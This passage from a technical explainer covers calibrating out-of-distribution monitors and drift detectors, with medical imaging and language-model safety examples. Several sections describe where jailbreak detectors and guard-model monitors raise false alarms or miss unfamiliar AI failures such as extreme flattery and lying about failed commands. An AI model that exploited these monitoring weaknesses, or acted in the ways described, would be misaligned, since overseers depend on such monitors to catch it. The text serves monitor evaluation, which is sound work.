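Each input used for calibration leaves one fewer for training. Suppose a team has 200 independent ordinary inputs with 50 Gaussian features, and wants to detect the unusual inputs described above, centred about seven standard deviations from the mean. The table shows three ways to divide the data. The detection rates assume a true false alarm rate of exactly 5%, and the last column shows how far the true rate may differ from a 5% target.

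| Training inputs | Calibration inputs | Detection rate | Range of true false alarm rates (90% of calibration sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 20 | 92% | 0.3% to 13.9% |
| 100 | 100 | 80% | 2.0% to 8.9% |
| 60 | 140 | 33% | 2.4% to 8.3% |

Moving 80 inputs from training to calibration makes the false alarm rate much more predictable but lowers detection by 12 points. Moving another 40 narrows the range of likely false alarm rates only slightly and ruins the score, because the 60 inputs left for training are barely enough to estimate a covariance matrix for 50 features. A simple score such as average brightness requires far less estimation, so its designers can use more of their data for calibration.

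### Getting more out of a small data set

Cross-conformal methods use each input for both fitting and calibration. The team could divide its 200 inputs into ten groups, fit the score on nine of them, score the tenth, and repeat until every group has been scored. Each fit uses 180 inputs, and all 200 inputs get a held-out score. Ten fits are quick for a covariance matrix but slow if each one means retraining a neural network. The guarantee is also weaker, because the average false alarm rate can be about twice the target in the worst case, although in practice it is usually close to the target. The Beta distribution no longer applies exactly, because the held-out scores come from overlapping training sets. Bates and colleagues use a single split partly for this reason.

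Using fewer features makes the score easier to estimate. With 100 training inputs, a threshold at the 95th percentile of the training distances flags about 13% of new ordinary inputs when the monitor uses 10 features, compared with 96% when it uses 50. However, the discarded features may be the ones that would have revealed a hazard.

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, tested monitors that flag unsafe behaviour in language models. They converted each model's internal activity into thousands of features and scored only those most often active on safe text. Compared with using all the features, this changed the AUROC by between −0.014 and +0.119 across six models, so discarding the other features rarely hurt detection. But they had about 206,000 safe examples per model, so the result is weak evidence about very small training sets.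 They also sorted the safe examples into clusters and warn that too many clusters would leave too few examples in each for a reliable covariance estimate.

The monitors still raised false alarms on harmless text from unfamiliar sources, at rates of 12% to 92%. Adjusting the scores within each cluster, using 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless data, cut the rates to 4.1% or less. That is little data, but someone has to find and label it first, including the unsafe examples.

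Shrinkage, the blending of covariance matrices used in the speech experiment, limits the effect of the flattest directions without dropping any features, but it also makes points that break a real pattern stand out less. In the earlier example of two features with a correlation of 0.9, the points (2, 2) and (2, −2) had squared distances of about 4 and 80. Blending the covariance matrix equally with one that has the same variances but no correlations halves the correlation and changes the distances to 5.5 and 14.5. Shrinkage also invalidates the textbook formulas for the threshold, so the team still needs a calibration set.

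Synthetic data can supply unlimited training images, but only with the variety that its designers thought to include. A threshold calibrated on synthetic images guarantees the false-alarm rate only for more synthetic images, and real ones may all score as slightly unusual. It therefore makes sense to train on synthetic data and save the scarce real data for calibration. If real images do score higher, calibration will raise the threshold, which limits false alarms but causes the monitor to miss more of the inputs it should catch.

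## Why do repeated checks for drift raise so many alarms?

A drift detector compares a batch of recent inputs, such as one day's patients, with reference data, so it can catch a slow change even when every single input looks fairly ordinary. A false alarm is an alarm on a batch from the same source as the reference data. Even a correctly calibrated test produces some false alarms, and they add up because the detector repeats the test, often on many features.

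### Two ways to compare a batch with the reference data

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares the distribution of one feature, such as age, in two samples. If 40% of the reference patients are under 50 but 52% of today's are, the gap at age 50 is 12 percentage points. The test finds the largest such gap at any age. With 200 patients in today's batch and a very large reference set, a largest gap of more than about 9.6 points triggers an alarm at the 5% level.

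The population stability index (PSI) sorts the values of a feature into bins and compares the share of the data in each bin. If bin *i* holds a share *r*ᵢ of the reference data and *s*ᵢ of the batch, then

PSI = Σ (*s*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ) ln(*s*ᵢ / *r*ᵢ).

Identical shares give a PSI of 0, and a common rule is to raise an alarm above 0.2.

The KS threshold falls as the batch grows, so the gap must exceed about 19 points to raise an alarm with 50 patients but only 6 points with 500. This keeps the false alarm rate at about 5%, but the test can detect only large drifts in small batches. PSI's threshold is 0.2 for every batch size, so its false alarms become more common as batches get smaller.

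### How false alarms accumulate

When nothing has changed, a daily test at the 5% level produces an average of 1.5 false alarms in 30 days. If the days are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Running the same test every hour would raise the average to 36.

Testing several features also raises the chance of a false alarm, as the four checks on the runway images did. With 14 independent features, each tested daily at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51% each day. The team would see false alarms on about 15 of the 30 days.

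Designers of such tests often use the average run length, the average number of checks until the first alarm. When there is no drift, a longer run length is better. For independent checks, it is one divided by the chance of a false alarm at each check, so with daily checks it is 20 days for one feature tested at 5% and about 2 days for 14 features. The average can mislead because short waits are common. When it is 20 days, about half of first false alarms come within 14 days.

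The simplest remedy is again to divide the tolerable rate among the tests, which statisticians call the Bonferroni correction. For 14 features and a daily limit of 5%, each feature gets a level of 5%/14, or 0.36%. This limits false alarms to 1.5 days in 30 on average. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the whole month below 5%, the team would have to divide by 14 × 30, for a level of 0.012%.

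The correction makes real drift harder to detect. In the example with 200 patients, the gap needed to trigger an alarm from the KS test rises from 9.6 points to 12.6 with the daily correction and 15.6 with the monthly one.

### Five detectors on data that hadn't changed

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured how often five common detectors raise false alarms in continuous use. He used a public data set on adults' incomes, with about 30,000 records and 14 features. On each of 30 simulated days, he drew a random batch from the same data as the reference set, so every alarm was false. He repeated this with five random seeds for each batch size.

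Two of the five detectors were the KS test and PSI, which used 10 bins and an alarm threshold of 0.2. Two others, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and least-squares density difference (LSDD), compare all the features at once. The fifth, adversarial validation, trains a classifier to tell the batch from the reference data and raises an alarm if the classifier's AUROC is at least 0.6.

PSI did far worse than the other methods on small batches. It raised alarms on all 30 days with batches of 50 records and stopped only when batches reached about 300. Adversarial validation averaged 3 alarm days with batches of 50 and 0.4 with batches of 200. The other three methods averaged less than one alarm day at every batch size.

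Part of the PSI result follows from its formula. When the shares differ only slightly, each term is close to (*s*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ)²/*r*ᵢ. In a random batch of *n* records with no drift, the average of (*s*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ)² is *r*ᵢ(1 − *r*ᵢ)/*n*. Adding up the terms for *B* bins gives an average PSI of roughly

(*B* − 1)/*n*.

With 10 bins and 50 records, the population stability index (PSI) averages 0.18 by chance alone, just below the alarm threshold of 0.2. Without drift, the PSI times the number of records roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with *B* − 1 degrees of freedom, where *B* is the number of bins. This gives the chance that a single feature's PSI exceeds 0.2. The table assumes 14 independent features and counts a day as an alarm day if any feature exceeds the threshold.

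| Batch size | Average PSI expected without drift | Alarm days expected in 30 | Alarm days Singh observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 29.9 | 30 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 6.7 | 29 |
| 150 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 0.045 | Practically none | 1.6 |

The calculation explains the constant alarms for batches of 50 but predicts far too few for batches of 100 and 150. Rare values may account for much of the difference. If a bin is empty in a batch, the logarithm is infinite, so the software has to substitute a small share for zero. A bin that holds 3% of the reference data would be empty in about 5% of batches of 100. If the software replaces the zero with 0.01%, that bin alone adds 0.17 to the index. A team using PSI would do better to draw many batches of the intended size from its own reference data and set the alarm threshold from the results.

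Singh also tested detection by gradually adding up to 20 years to people's ages. With the largest shift, the KS test raised alarms on 90% of the days with drift, PSI on 84%, LSDD on 74% and adversarial validation on 46%. MMD never raised one. A detector that compares all the features at once avoids testing each one separately, but it can miss a change in just one of 14 features because the other 13 stay the same.

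The study is limited evidence for choosing between the detectors because it has one author, uses one data set, and has unreliable results for the Bonferroni correction. It gives 5%/14 as about 0.7%, but the correct figure is about 0.36%. According to the text, the correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the table has identical figures with and without it for all three detectors and every batch size.

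The supposedly uncorrected figures are also suspiciously low. MMD and LSDD each run one test a day, so at the 5% level they should have raised false alarms on about 1.5 days in 30. Across all batch sizes, they averaged 0.2 and 0.3, and the KS test averaged 0.2 even with 14 features. This may be because the software used a strict threshold in both sets of runs. If so, the comparison was unfair to PSI, and the uncorrected tests would raise many more false alarms than the table shows. The finding about PSI and small batches is more reliable, because the correction doesn't affect it and the formula predicts at least some of it.

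### Drift that a small sample can't show

Larger batches reduce both false alarms and missed drift, but they take longer to collect. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, using 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital system. They compressed each image into a list of features, added the outputs of a model that detects 14 kinds of abnormality, and used MMD to compare two sets of images. They treated a p-value below 5% as drift and did not correct for repeated tests.

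In one experiment, researchers replaced a growing share of the newer set, up to half, with images of men. With 500 images in each set, the p-value never fell below 10%, but with 4,000 it fell below 5% once they had replaced 40% of the newer set. A hospital that takes 100 chest X-rays a day would need 40 days to collect 4,000.

This is a large drift to miss. If half the patients were men initially, replacing 40% of the images with images of men would raise the share of men to 70%. Counting men and women in the patient records could detect that change with about 100 patients. A general test on image features is more useful for changes that nobody has thought to record.

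Sensitivity also varied with the patients' age. The test detected a 5% enrichment with patients aged 18 to 35, but detected enrichment with patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. Kore and colleagues couldn't explain the difference, and they warn that a detector might protect some groups of patients better than others.

They also tested the method on a real change, the arrival of COVID-19 in March 2020. Each comparison used 500 images from one period and 500 from an earlier one, with a 30-day gap between them. The test detected the change after a delay, while the model's average AUROC hardly moved. Although such a test has little sensitivity to some kinds of drift, it would still raise false alarms. If a hospital ran it once a month on fresh data, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 46%.

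### Adding up small deviations

These tests start afresh with every batch, so a small change that persists for weeks may never trigger an alarm. Control charts, which manufacturers have long used to monitor production lines, instead track a measurement over time. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, which recommends them for medical AI, says that a good chart detects important changes as quickly as possible while keeping the false alarm rate below a preset limit. It adds that each alarm can require the hospital to look for the cause with help from the model's developer, clinicians, IT staff and statisticians.

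The simplest control chart raises an alarm when a measurement lies more than three standard deviations from its normal mean. On Gaussian data this happens by chance once in 370 checks, so the average run length is 370. A team that checks 14 independent charts daily would see its first false alarm after an average of 27 days.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart remembers earlier deviations. It works as follows:

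1. Convert each new measurement into *y*, the number of standard deviations above or below the normal mean.
2. Add *y* to a running upper sum and subtract an allowance, *k*. If the result is negative, reset the sum to zero.
3. Keep a lower sum in the same way for downward changes, using −*y* instead of *y*.
4. Raise an alarm when either sum exceeds a threshold, *h*.

In symbols, the two sums are

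*S*⁺ᵢ = max(0, *S*⁺ᵢ₋₁ + *y*ᵢ − *k*) and *S*⁻ᵢ = max(0, *S*⁻ᵢ₋₁ − *y*ᵢ − *k*).

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* works through an example with a normal mean of 50, a standard deviation of 5, *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5. From the eighth reading on, the true mean is about 1.3 standard deviations higher.

| Reading | Value | *y* | Upper sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
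| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

The chart raises an alarm at the twelfth reading, the fifth after the change. The simpler chart raised no alarm because no single reading came near its three-sigma limit of 65. A lasting change builds up in the chart's sums, while the effect of one unusual reading fades. Earlier in the series, for example, an unusually high reading of 60.7 pushed the upper sum to 2.13, but the allowance and a low reading brought it back to 0.67 at the next step.

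The chapter also compares average run lengths for the two charts.

| Change in the mean (standard deviations) | Three-sigma chart | CUSUM chart |
|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM chart detects small changes much faster and raises fewer false alarms. It is slightly slower to detect changes of three standard deviations or more, so engineers often run both charts together.

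### How the settings trade false alarms for delay

Raising *h* lengthens the wait for a false alarm, but it also delays detection because the sum has further to climb. The allowance *k* determines which changes the chart detects well. After a change of δ standard deviations, the sum rises by an average of δ − *k* at each step, ignoring the resets, so a chart with *k* larger than δ can detect the change only by chance. According to the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026), *k* = δ/2 gives the shortest delay for a given average run length without drift.

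Prathapan, Samala and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, measured the trade-off in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*. They simulated a performance measure that fell from 0.86 to 0.83, or 0.6 standard deviations. Each row of the table averages 1,000 runs.

| *h* | *k* | Average days between false alarms | Average delay in days |
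|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 404 | 26.5 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1,251 | 37.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 8,197 | 184 |
| 5 | 1 | 62,519 | 424 |

The last chart would give a false alarm about once in 170 years, but it would take more than a year to detect the drop. None of these settings follows the δ/2 rule, which would give *k* = 0.3. By a standard approximation, *k* = 0.3 and *h* = 7 would shorten the delay from about 27 days to 22 without more false alarms than the first row.

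Larger changes are easier to detect. In a second experiment, Prathapan and colleagues applied a noise-reducing filter to the mammograms given to a cancer-detection model, which raised its specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly cleared, from 83.7% to 87.6%. The increase was about 1.6 standard deviations. With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, the chart took an average of 4.1 days to detect the change and averaged 990 days between false alarms. The 990-day figure may be too high, since the textbook value for the same settings on Gaussian data is 465. With *k* = 1 and *h* = 4, the reported figure was 14,979 days, but each run had only 60 days before the change, so this estimate is based on about four false alarms.

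Calculating specificity requires knowing which patients were healthy, and hospitals often learn that late. In *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis*, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026) later tracked the share of tests that the model called negative instead, which is available immediately. The chart took an average of 5 days to detect a drift of 1.5 standard deviations and went 293 days between false alarms. Prathapan has also presented a software tool that takes an acceptable false alarm rate, chooses *k* and *h*, and estimates the detection delay for a drift of a given size.

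All of these run lengths assume that the normal mean is known. If a hospital estimates it from 30 ordinary days, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.18 standard deviations, and a CUSUM chart adds that error to its sums every day. By the same approximation, an error of this size cuts the textbook chart's average run length from 465 days to about 220. (A small calibration set is therefore a problem for drift detectors as well as for OOD monitors.)

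### OOD scores on a control chart

A drift detector can also use the scores of an OOD monitor. In another FDA study, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) scored each medical image by the similarity of its features to the average features of the training images. A three-sigma limit on these scores flagged single images, and a CUSUM chart tracked each day's average score.

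On single images, the three-sigma limit gave many more false alarms than the 0.27% that Gaussian scores would produce. In one task, the monitor had to accept horizontal CT slices and flag vertical ones. It flagged about 98% of the vertical slices, but also 12% or 15% of the horizontal ones (the paper gives both figures). At 100 horizontal slices a day, that would be at least 12 false alarms, whereas the chart, with one decision a day, could give at most one.

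To test the chart, Zamzmi and colleagues simulated 60 days with 100 slices each. Vertical slices made up 0–1% of the images in the first month and 3–5% in the second. The CUSUM chart raised an alarm two days after the change. A three-sigma chart of the same daily averages raised its first alarm on day 34, after which the averages mostly stayed just inside its limits. A few vertical slices among 100 barely move the daily average, so detecting the change takes several days of data.

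An earlier version of the study, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024), includes results for several allowances. Raising *k* from 0.10 to 0.75 increased the delay from two days to four for CT slices and from one to two for chest X-rays. No setting produced a false alarm, but the drift-free period lasted only 30 days, so by the 3/*n* rule from the previous section, the true rate could be as high as one false alarm every ten days.

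False alarms did appear in a harder test, in which X-rays of children entered a stream of adult X-rays. The chart detected the change within a day but had raised alarms before it. Zamzmi and colleagues suggest that the children's wide age range may be partly responsible, because X-rays of older teenagers look much like those of adults. This explanation isn't fully convincing, since such images should make the drift harder to detect and wouldn't obviously cause alarms before it began. A larger *k* might have prevented the false alarms but delayed detection.

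These were simulations with sudden changes, and the researchers did not study what a hospital should do after an alarm. They also point out that the chart can't identify the cause of a drift. After an alarm in the last test, for example, staff might suspect a change in patients' ages when the real cause was a new scanner.

### Charts for two commercial X-ray products

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026), Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues tried control charts on two commercial AI products that read chest X-rays. They installed federated monitoring software at two British hospital trusts, so patient data stayed at each site and only summary results went to a central dashboard. They ran old X-rays through the products, so no patient's care depended on the study.

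The researchers made two CUSUM charts for each abnormality that a product could report, one to detect a doubling of the odds that the product would report it and the other to detect a halving. The charts adjusted for age and sex, so a run of older patients wouldn't by itself look like drift. Suppose a product would normally report an abnormality in 10% of similar patients. Doubling the odds would raise this to about 18%. Each positive report therefore adds ln(0.18/0.10), or about 0.6, to the upper sum, and each negative one subtracts about 0.1.

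Luis and colleagues set each threshold by simulating 5,000 series of results without drift and choosing a value that gave about a 5% chance of a false alarm over a whole series, rather than on each day as in a daily test. The chance would grow if monitoring ran longer than the simulated series. The charts were tuned to large changes, so they would be slow to detect a smaller one, such as a 20% rise in the odds.

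At the site with usable data, the charts signalled drift for three abnormalities with one product and for one with the other. Luis and colleagues think having so few signals helps avoid alert fatigue, but they did not correct for running many charts and acknowledge that some signals may be due to chance. If 80 charts each had a 5% chance of a false signal, for example, an average of four would signal by chance alone.

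The charts that raised no alarms may also have missed real changes. The study tracked how often human readers agreed with the AI, to see whether they were starting to trust it too much. At the second site, a statistical analysis of all four readers together found that agreement rose over ten sessions, but none of the readers' individual CUSUM charts crossed its limit.

The system also checked single images, using the squared Mahalanobis distance, and flagged 78 of 898, or 8.7%. Much of that rate came from how the researchers set the threshold. They randomly resampled the same images 1,000 times, took the 90th percentile of the distances in each resample, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those values. Such a threshold will flag somewhat less than 10% of almost any collection, even if every image is good. Most of the flagged images did have a visible issue, such as poor positioning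 or an implant, but the study did not test whether the AI products misread them.

At the second site, the monitoring software kept its raw data for only 30 days. The data was gone when the researchers came to extract it, so they could not analyse the site's images or AI outputs. If a drift alarm had taken longer than a month to appear, staff would have had little data left to investigate.

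## Does a calibrated threshold stay valid in use?

A calibration set, however large, makes the false alarm rate predictable only for new inputs like those in the set. After deployment, cameras age, seasons change and new users arrive. If such a change raises the scores of ordinary inputs, the false alarm rate rises even though the threshold is the same.

### What exchangeability requires

The conformal threshold's guarantee holds only if the data is exchangeable, which roughly means that the calibration inputs and the new input come from one source in no special order. If the new image comes from a different camera, its score is no longer equally likely to fall in any of the gaps between the calibration scores, and it may tend to be higher than most of them.

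Suppose the scores of ordinary images follow a Gaussian distribution, and a harmless change, such as a new camera, shifts every score by the same amount. The table shows how the false alarm rate changes if the threshold stays the same.

| Change in ordinary scores (standard deviations) | Target of 5% | Target of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.1% |
| +0.5 | 12.6% | 0.48% |
| +1 | 26% | 1.8% |
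| −0.5 | 1.6% | 0.02% |

When scores rise, the false-alarm rate grows by a larger factor if the target is stricter. A rise of one standard deviation multiplies the 5% rate by about 5 and the 0.1% rate by about 18. A fall in scores reduces false alarms, but if unusual inputs also score lower, the monitor will miss more of them, and operators are unlikely to notice.

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) uses the total variation distance between the old and new data to limit how far the false alarm rate can move. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. A score above the threshold is one such event, so the false alarm rate can't rise by more than this distance. For the shift of 0.5 standard deviations, the distance is about 20 percentage points, which limits the rate to about 25%. The actual rate is 12.6%.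 However, engineers would need to know the distance to use this limit, and *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls it impractical to estimate without the formulas for both distributions.

Another option is to give recent calibration scores more weight than old ones. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends this for slow drift but warns that it reduces the effective sample size. If each score counts 1% less than the one after it, even an unlimited number of scores is equivalent to only about 200 equally weighted ones. The recent scores must also come from ordinary inputs, and in a deployed system somebody has to check that they do.

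### From curated prompts to real users

Language models are a good test of whether thresholds transfer, because developers often calibrate on curated prompts and then serve the public. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) examined detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model produce content it would normally refuse. The study set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. It then measured what share of 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts, each detector flagged.

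| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

The columns are four chat models. The first four detectors use a model's internal signals, while perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the text. MTK is the closest to an OOD monitor because it flags prompts whose internal patterns differ from those of harmless ones. On a service with a million harmless prompts a day, MTK would raise between 116,000 and 272,000 false alarms instead of the intended 50,000.

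A threshold set on only 200 prompts will miss its target somewhat by chance. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that chance alone would rarely push the false alarm rate above about 9%, and 16 of the 20 rates in the table are higher. When they calibrated MTK on equally small samples from ToxicChat, its false alarm rate was lower than with the Dolly threshold, so the source of the prompts mattered more than their number.

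The result was similar on WildChat, a second collection of real conversations, where 19 of the 20 combinations exceeded 5%. WildChat's labels are automatic, so some prompts labeled harmless may have warranted an alarm. But removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak attempt changed the results little.

Part of the explanation is that MTK and the linear probe had already used other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text. They therefore scored new Dolly prompts as especially normal, which put the threshold too low for prompts from other sources. This can't be the full explanation, because the perplexity detector uses no such examples and its false alarm rate still rose to between 12% and 17%.

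Calibrating on real users' prompts largely solved the problem. With a threshold from ToxicChat, MTK flagged between 3.2% and 5.4% of other harmless ToxicChat prompts. Thresholds also transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though not perfectly. However, calibrating on real prompts raises the threshold, so the detector catches fewer of the prompts it is meant to find. A new service may also have no real traffic to calibrate on. *WildTrace* (Zhang, Liu and Wei, 2026) reports the same difficulty with detectors that try to tell whether a text was in a model's training data. They often need matching validation data to set a good threshold, and deployments rarely have it.

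### What an OOD detector adds to a safety classifier

A false alarm rate measured on familiar data can also make a monitor look better than it would be in use. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava et al., 2026) tested whether OOD detectors help catch kinds of bad behaviour that a safety classifier was not trained on. Its benchmark, MOOD, has a restricted training set and seven test sets of unfamiliar failures, such as extreme flattery and lying about failed software commands.

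The safety classifier, or guard model, is a language model trained to label conversations as safe or unsafe. Feng and colleagues added a multiple of an OOD score to its output. For the score, they tried perplexity and the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's internal features, separately and together. They set every threshold to flag 1% of safe conversations from the same source as the training data.

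At that rate, the guard model alone detected 39% of the unfamiliar failures on average, and adding OOD detection raised this to about 45%. (The figure is 45.7% in the main results, for both OOD scores together, and 44.8% in an appendix.) A service that handled a million safe conversations and 1,000 of these unfamiliar failures would get about 10,000 false alarms with or without OOD detection, but adding it would catch around 450 failures instead of 390. More than 95% of the alarms would still be false.

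The guard model alone could achieve nearly the same gain by raising more alarms. At a false alarm rate of 2%, it detected 44.1% of failures, so adding OOD detection helped about as much as allowing one extra false alarm per 100 safe conversations. At a stricter rate of 0.5%, the benefit of OOD detection shrank to between one and two percentage points. The benefit also varied by type of failure. Detection of extreme flattery rose from 50% to 60%, but detection of insecure code stayed below 2%. The method does save computing power, since a small guard model with both OOD scores did about as well as one 20 times larger without them.

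The 1% rate did not hold for unfamiliar but harmless conversations. Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, while the version with the Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. These are unneeded rejections rather than strict false alarms, since Swahili was not in the training data, but the effect on Swahili speakers would be the same.

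Even a small share of such users could cancel the benefit. If 1% of safe conversations were in Swahili, the combined monitor would flag about 2% of all safe conversations. At that false alarm rate, the guard model alone could detect 44% of failures, almost as many as the combination.

Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to compute the Mahalanobis distance cut the false alarm rate from 98.4% to 7.6% without lowering the average detection rate. The original conversations probably varied little in the features that set Swahili apart, so a few examples were enough to make those features look normal. This is encouraging, but somebody first had to notice the problem and confirm that the conversations were harmless. A developer would have to do the same for every language, dialect and profession that the monitor flags as unusual.

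### The temptation to recalibrate continuously

Updating the monitor automatically from recent inputs would avoid that work. For example, it could reset its threshold every night to the 95th percentile of all scores from the past 30 days. A new camera would then cause extra false alarms for a few weeks at most.

But such a monitor also adapts to changes that it should report. Suppose dirt builds up on a camera lens and raises the scores by 0.02 standard deviations a day. After 100 days, a fixed threshold that began with a 5% false alarm rate would flag 64% of images, and somebody would surely check the camera. The nightly threshold would flag about 9% on both day 40 and day 100, because it lags about two weeks behind the dirt. Its alarm rate would stay at that level even as the lens got dirtier.

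If the scores were rising because of longer summer days instead, the nightly threshold would be right and the fixed one would raise many false alarms. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which is happening.

### How a monitor can poison itself

The risk is greater when the monitor updates its score as well as its threshold. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) develops a theory of monitors that store examples from the data they receive. One type stores inputs that look ordinary, and another builds a dictionary of inputs that look unusual. Neither receives labels that identify which inputs really were ordinary.

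The dictionary can go wrong through a feedback loop:

1. From each batch of inputs, the monitor stores a fixed fraction with the highest scores.
2. If the batch contains nothing unusual, the monitor stores ordinary inputs anyway.
3. New ordinary inputs that resemble the stored ones now get higher scores.
4. The monitor is therefore more likely to store ordinary inputs from the next batch.

Let ρ be the share of the dictionary that is really ordinary data. Across 4.3 million additions, the chance that the next stored input was ordinary followed an almost straight line, *a* + *b*ρ. The intercept *a* is the chance of a mistake with a clean dictionary, and the slope *b* measures how strongly old mistakes cause new ones, much like the reproduction number of an epidemic. If *b* is below 1, ρ settles where ρ = *a* + *b*ρ, which gives

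ρ = *a* / (1 − *b*),

or 1 if this is greater than 1. If *b* is 1 or more, ordinary data eventually fills the whole dictionary.

The contamination rate is the share of incoming inputs that really are unusual. The table's last column is calculated from Balachandran's measured values of *a* and *b*.

| Contamination rate | *a* | *b* | Share of dictionary that ends up ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 97% |
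| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 88% |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 74% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 20% |

The dictionary degrades most when unusual inputs are rare, as they normally are for a safety monitor. Balachandran defines the critical contamination rate as the lowest rate at which the ordinary share settles at half or more, and puts it at about 1% when unusual inputs arrive in bursts. The true figure could be lower, since 1% was the lowest rate tested. In the table, the dictionary improves as contamination rises, although the term "critical contamination rate" may suggest the opposite.

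The tests covered 96 combinations of networks and data, including photographs, text and scanned documents. With bursts and a contamination rate of at most 10%, updates lowered the dictionary monitor's AUROC by an average of 0.163, and by 0.114 in a repeat with new random seeds. The dictionary monitor also ended up flagging almost nothing, so an operator who counted only false alarms would have thought it was improving. Updates lowered the AUROC of the monitor that stored ordinary-looking inputs by only about 0.03.

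Balachandran's remedy is to decide whether to store each input by comparing it with a fixed reserve of ordinary data, never with the dictionary. Inputs already stored then cannot affect what is stored next, and in the main tests ordinary data never exceeded 11.1% of the dictionary. But even a clean dictionary did not improve detection, so there was little reason to keep a dictionary. The guarantee also assumes that new ordinary inputs remain exchangeable with the reserve, and drift breaks that assumption.

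### Recalibrating the threshold without labels

Even with everything left fixed, a threshold set on training data for a 10% false alarm rate gave an average of 19.4% on new ordinary data. Balachandran attributes this to drift between the training and test data, though part of the increase may occur because training inputs tend to score lower than new ones, as described earlier.

Balachandran therefore proposes keeping the score fixed and recalibrating only the threshold, using recent inputs without labels. The difficulty is that some of those inputs may be unusual. The method first estimates an upper limit on their share and then allows fewer alarms to make up for it. Here is how it works for a target of α = 10% and 4,000 recent inputs:

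1. Convert each recent score into a p-value, the share of old ordinary data that scores at least as high. Without drift, about half of ordinary inputs should have p-values above 0.5, while unusual inputs should mostly have small ones.
2. Count the p-values above 0.5. If there are 1,800 instead of the 2,000 expected from purely ordinary data, the estimated contamination rate is 1 − 1,800/2,000, or 10%.
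3. Add a margin for chance. At the 95% confidence level used here, it is about 4.3 percentage points, which gives an upper estimate of 14.3%.
4. Multiply the target by the remaining share, 10% × (1 − 0.143) = 8.6%, and subtract another 2.2 points for chance. Set the threshold so that 6.4% of the recent inputs exceed it.

To see why this controls false alarms, let π be the true contamination rate, *F* the false alarm rate and *A* the share of all inputs flagged. False alarms make up a share (1 − π)*F* of all inputs. This share is at most *A*, so *F* can't exceed *A*/(1 − π). If the method keeps *A* below α(1 − π), then *F* stays below α.

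The same limit also restricts how many unusual inputs the monitor can catch. In the example, it can flag only 6.4% of all inputs. If 10% of all inputs are unusual, it can catch at most 64% of the unusual ones, even if its score ranks every unusual input above every ordinary one.

Balachandran tested the method in 1,695 runs where the old threshold produced at least 1.2 times the intended false alarms and the contamination rate was at most 10%. The mean false alarm rate was 4.2%, and the highest in any run was 7.5%. The method kept a median of 67% of the detection rate of an ideal threshold set with labelled data, and 63% in the repeat with new seeds. Some of the loss comes from a cautious threshold, since the false alarm rate was less than half the target.

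The guarantee depends on two main assumptions, the first being that recent inputs are independent draws from the current mixture of data. Inputs that arrive in bursts violate this assumption, although the false alarm rate stayed below the target in all 840 runs with bursts. A version of the guarantee covers bursts, but with 4,000 inputs in bursts of up to 100, its margin for chance is about 40 percentage points. This is larger than a 10% target, so a monitor with that target could never raise an alarm.

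The second assumption is that the upper estimate of contamination isn't too low. It could be too low if many unusual inputs have p-values above 0.5 and are therefore counted as ordinary. Drift that makes ordinary inputs look more unusual raises the estimate, so the estimate is still high enough if drift raises it at least as much as the miscounted inputs lower it. Nobody can check this without labels, but operators can instead choose a maximum contamination rate in advance. The guarantee then holds as long as the true rate stays below that maximum.

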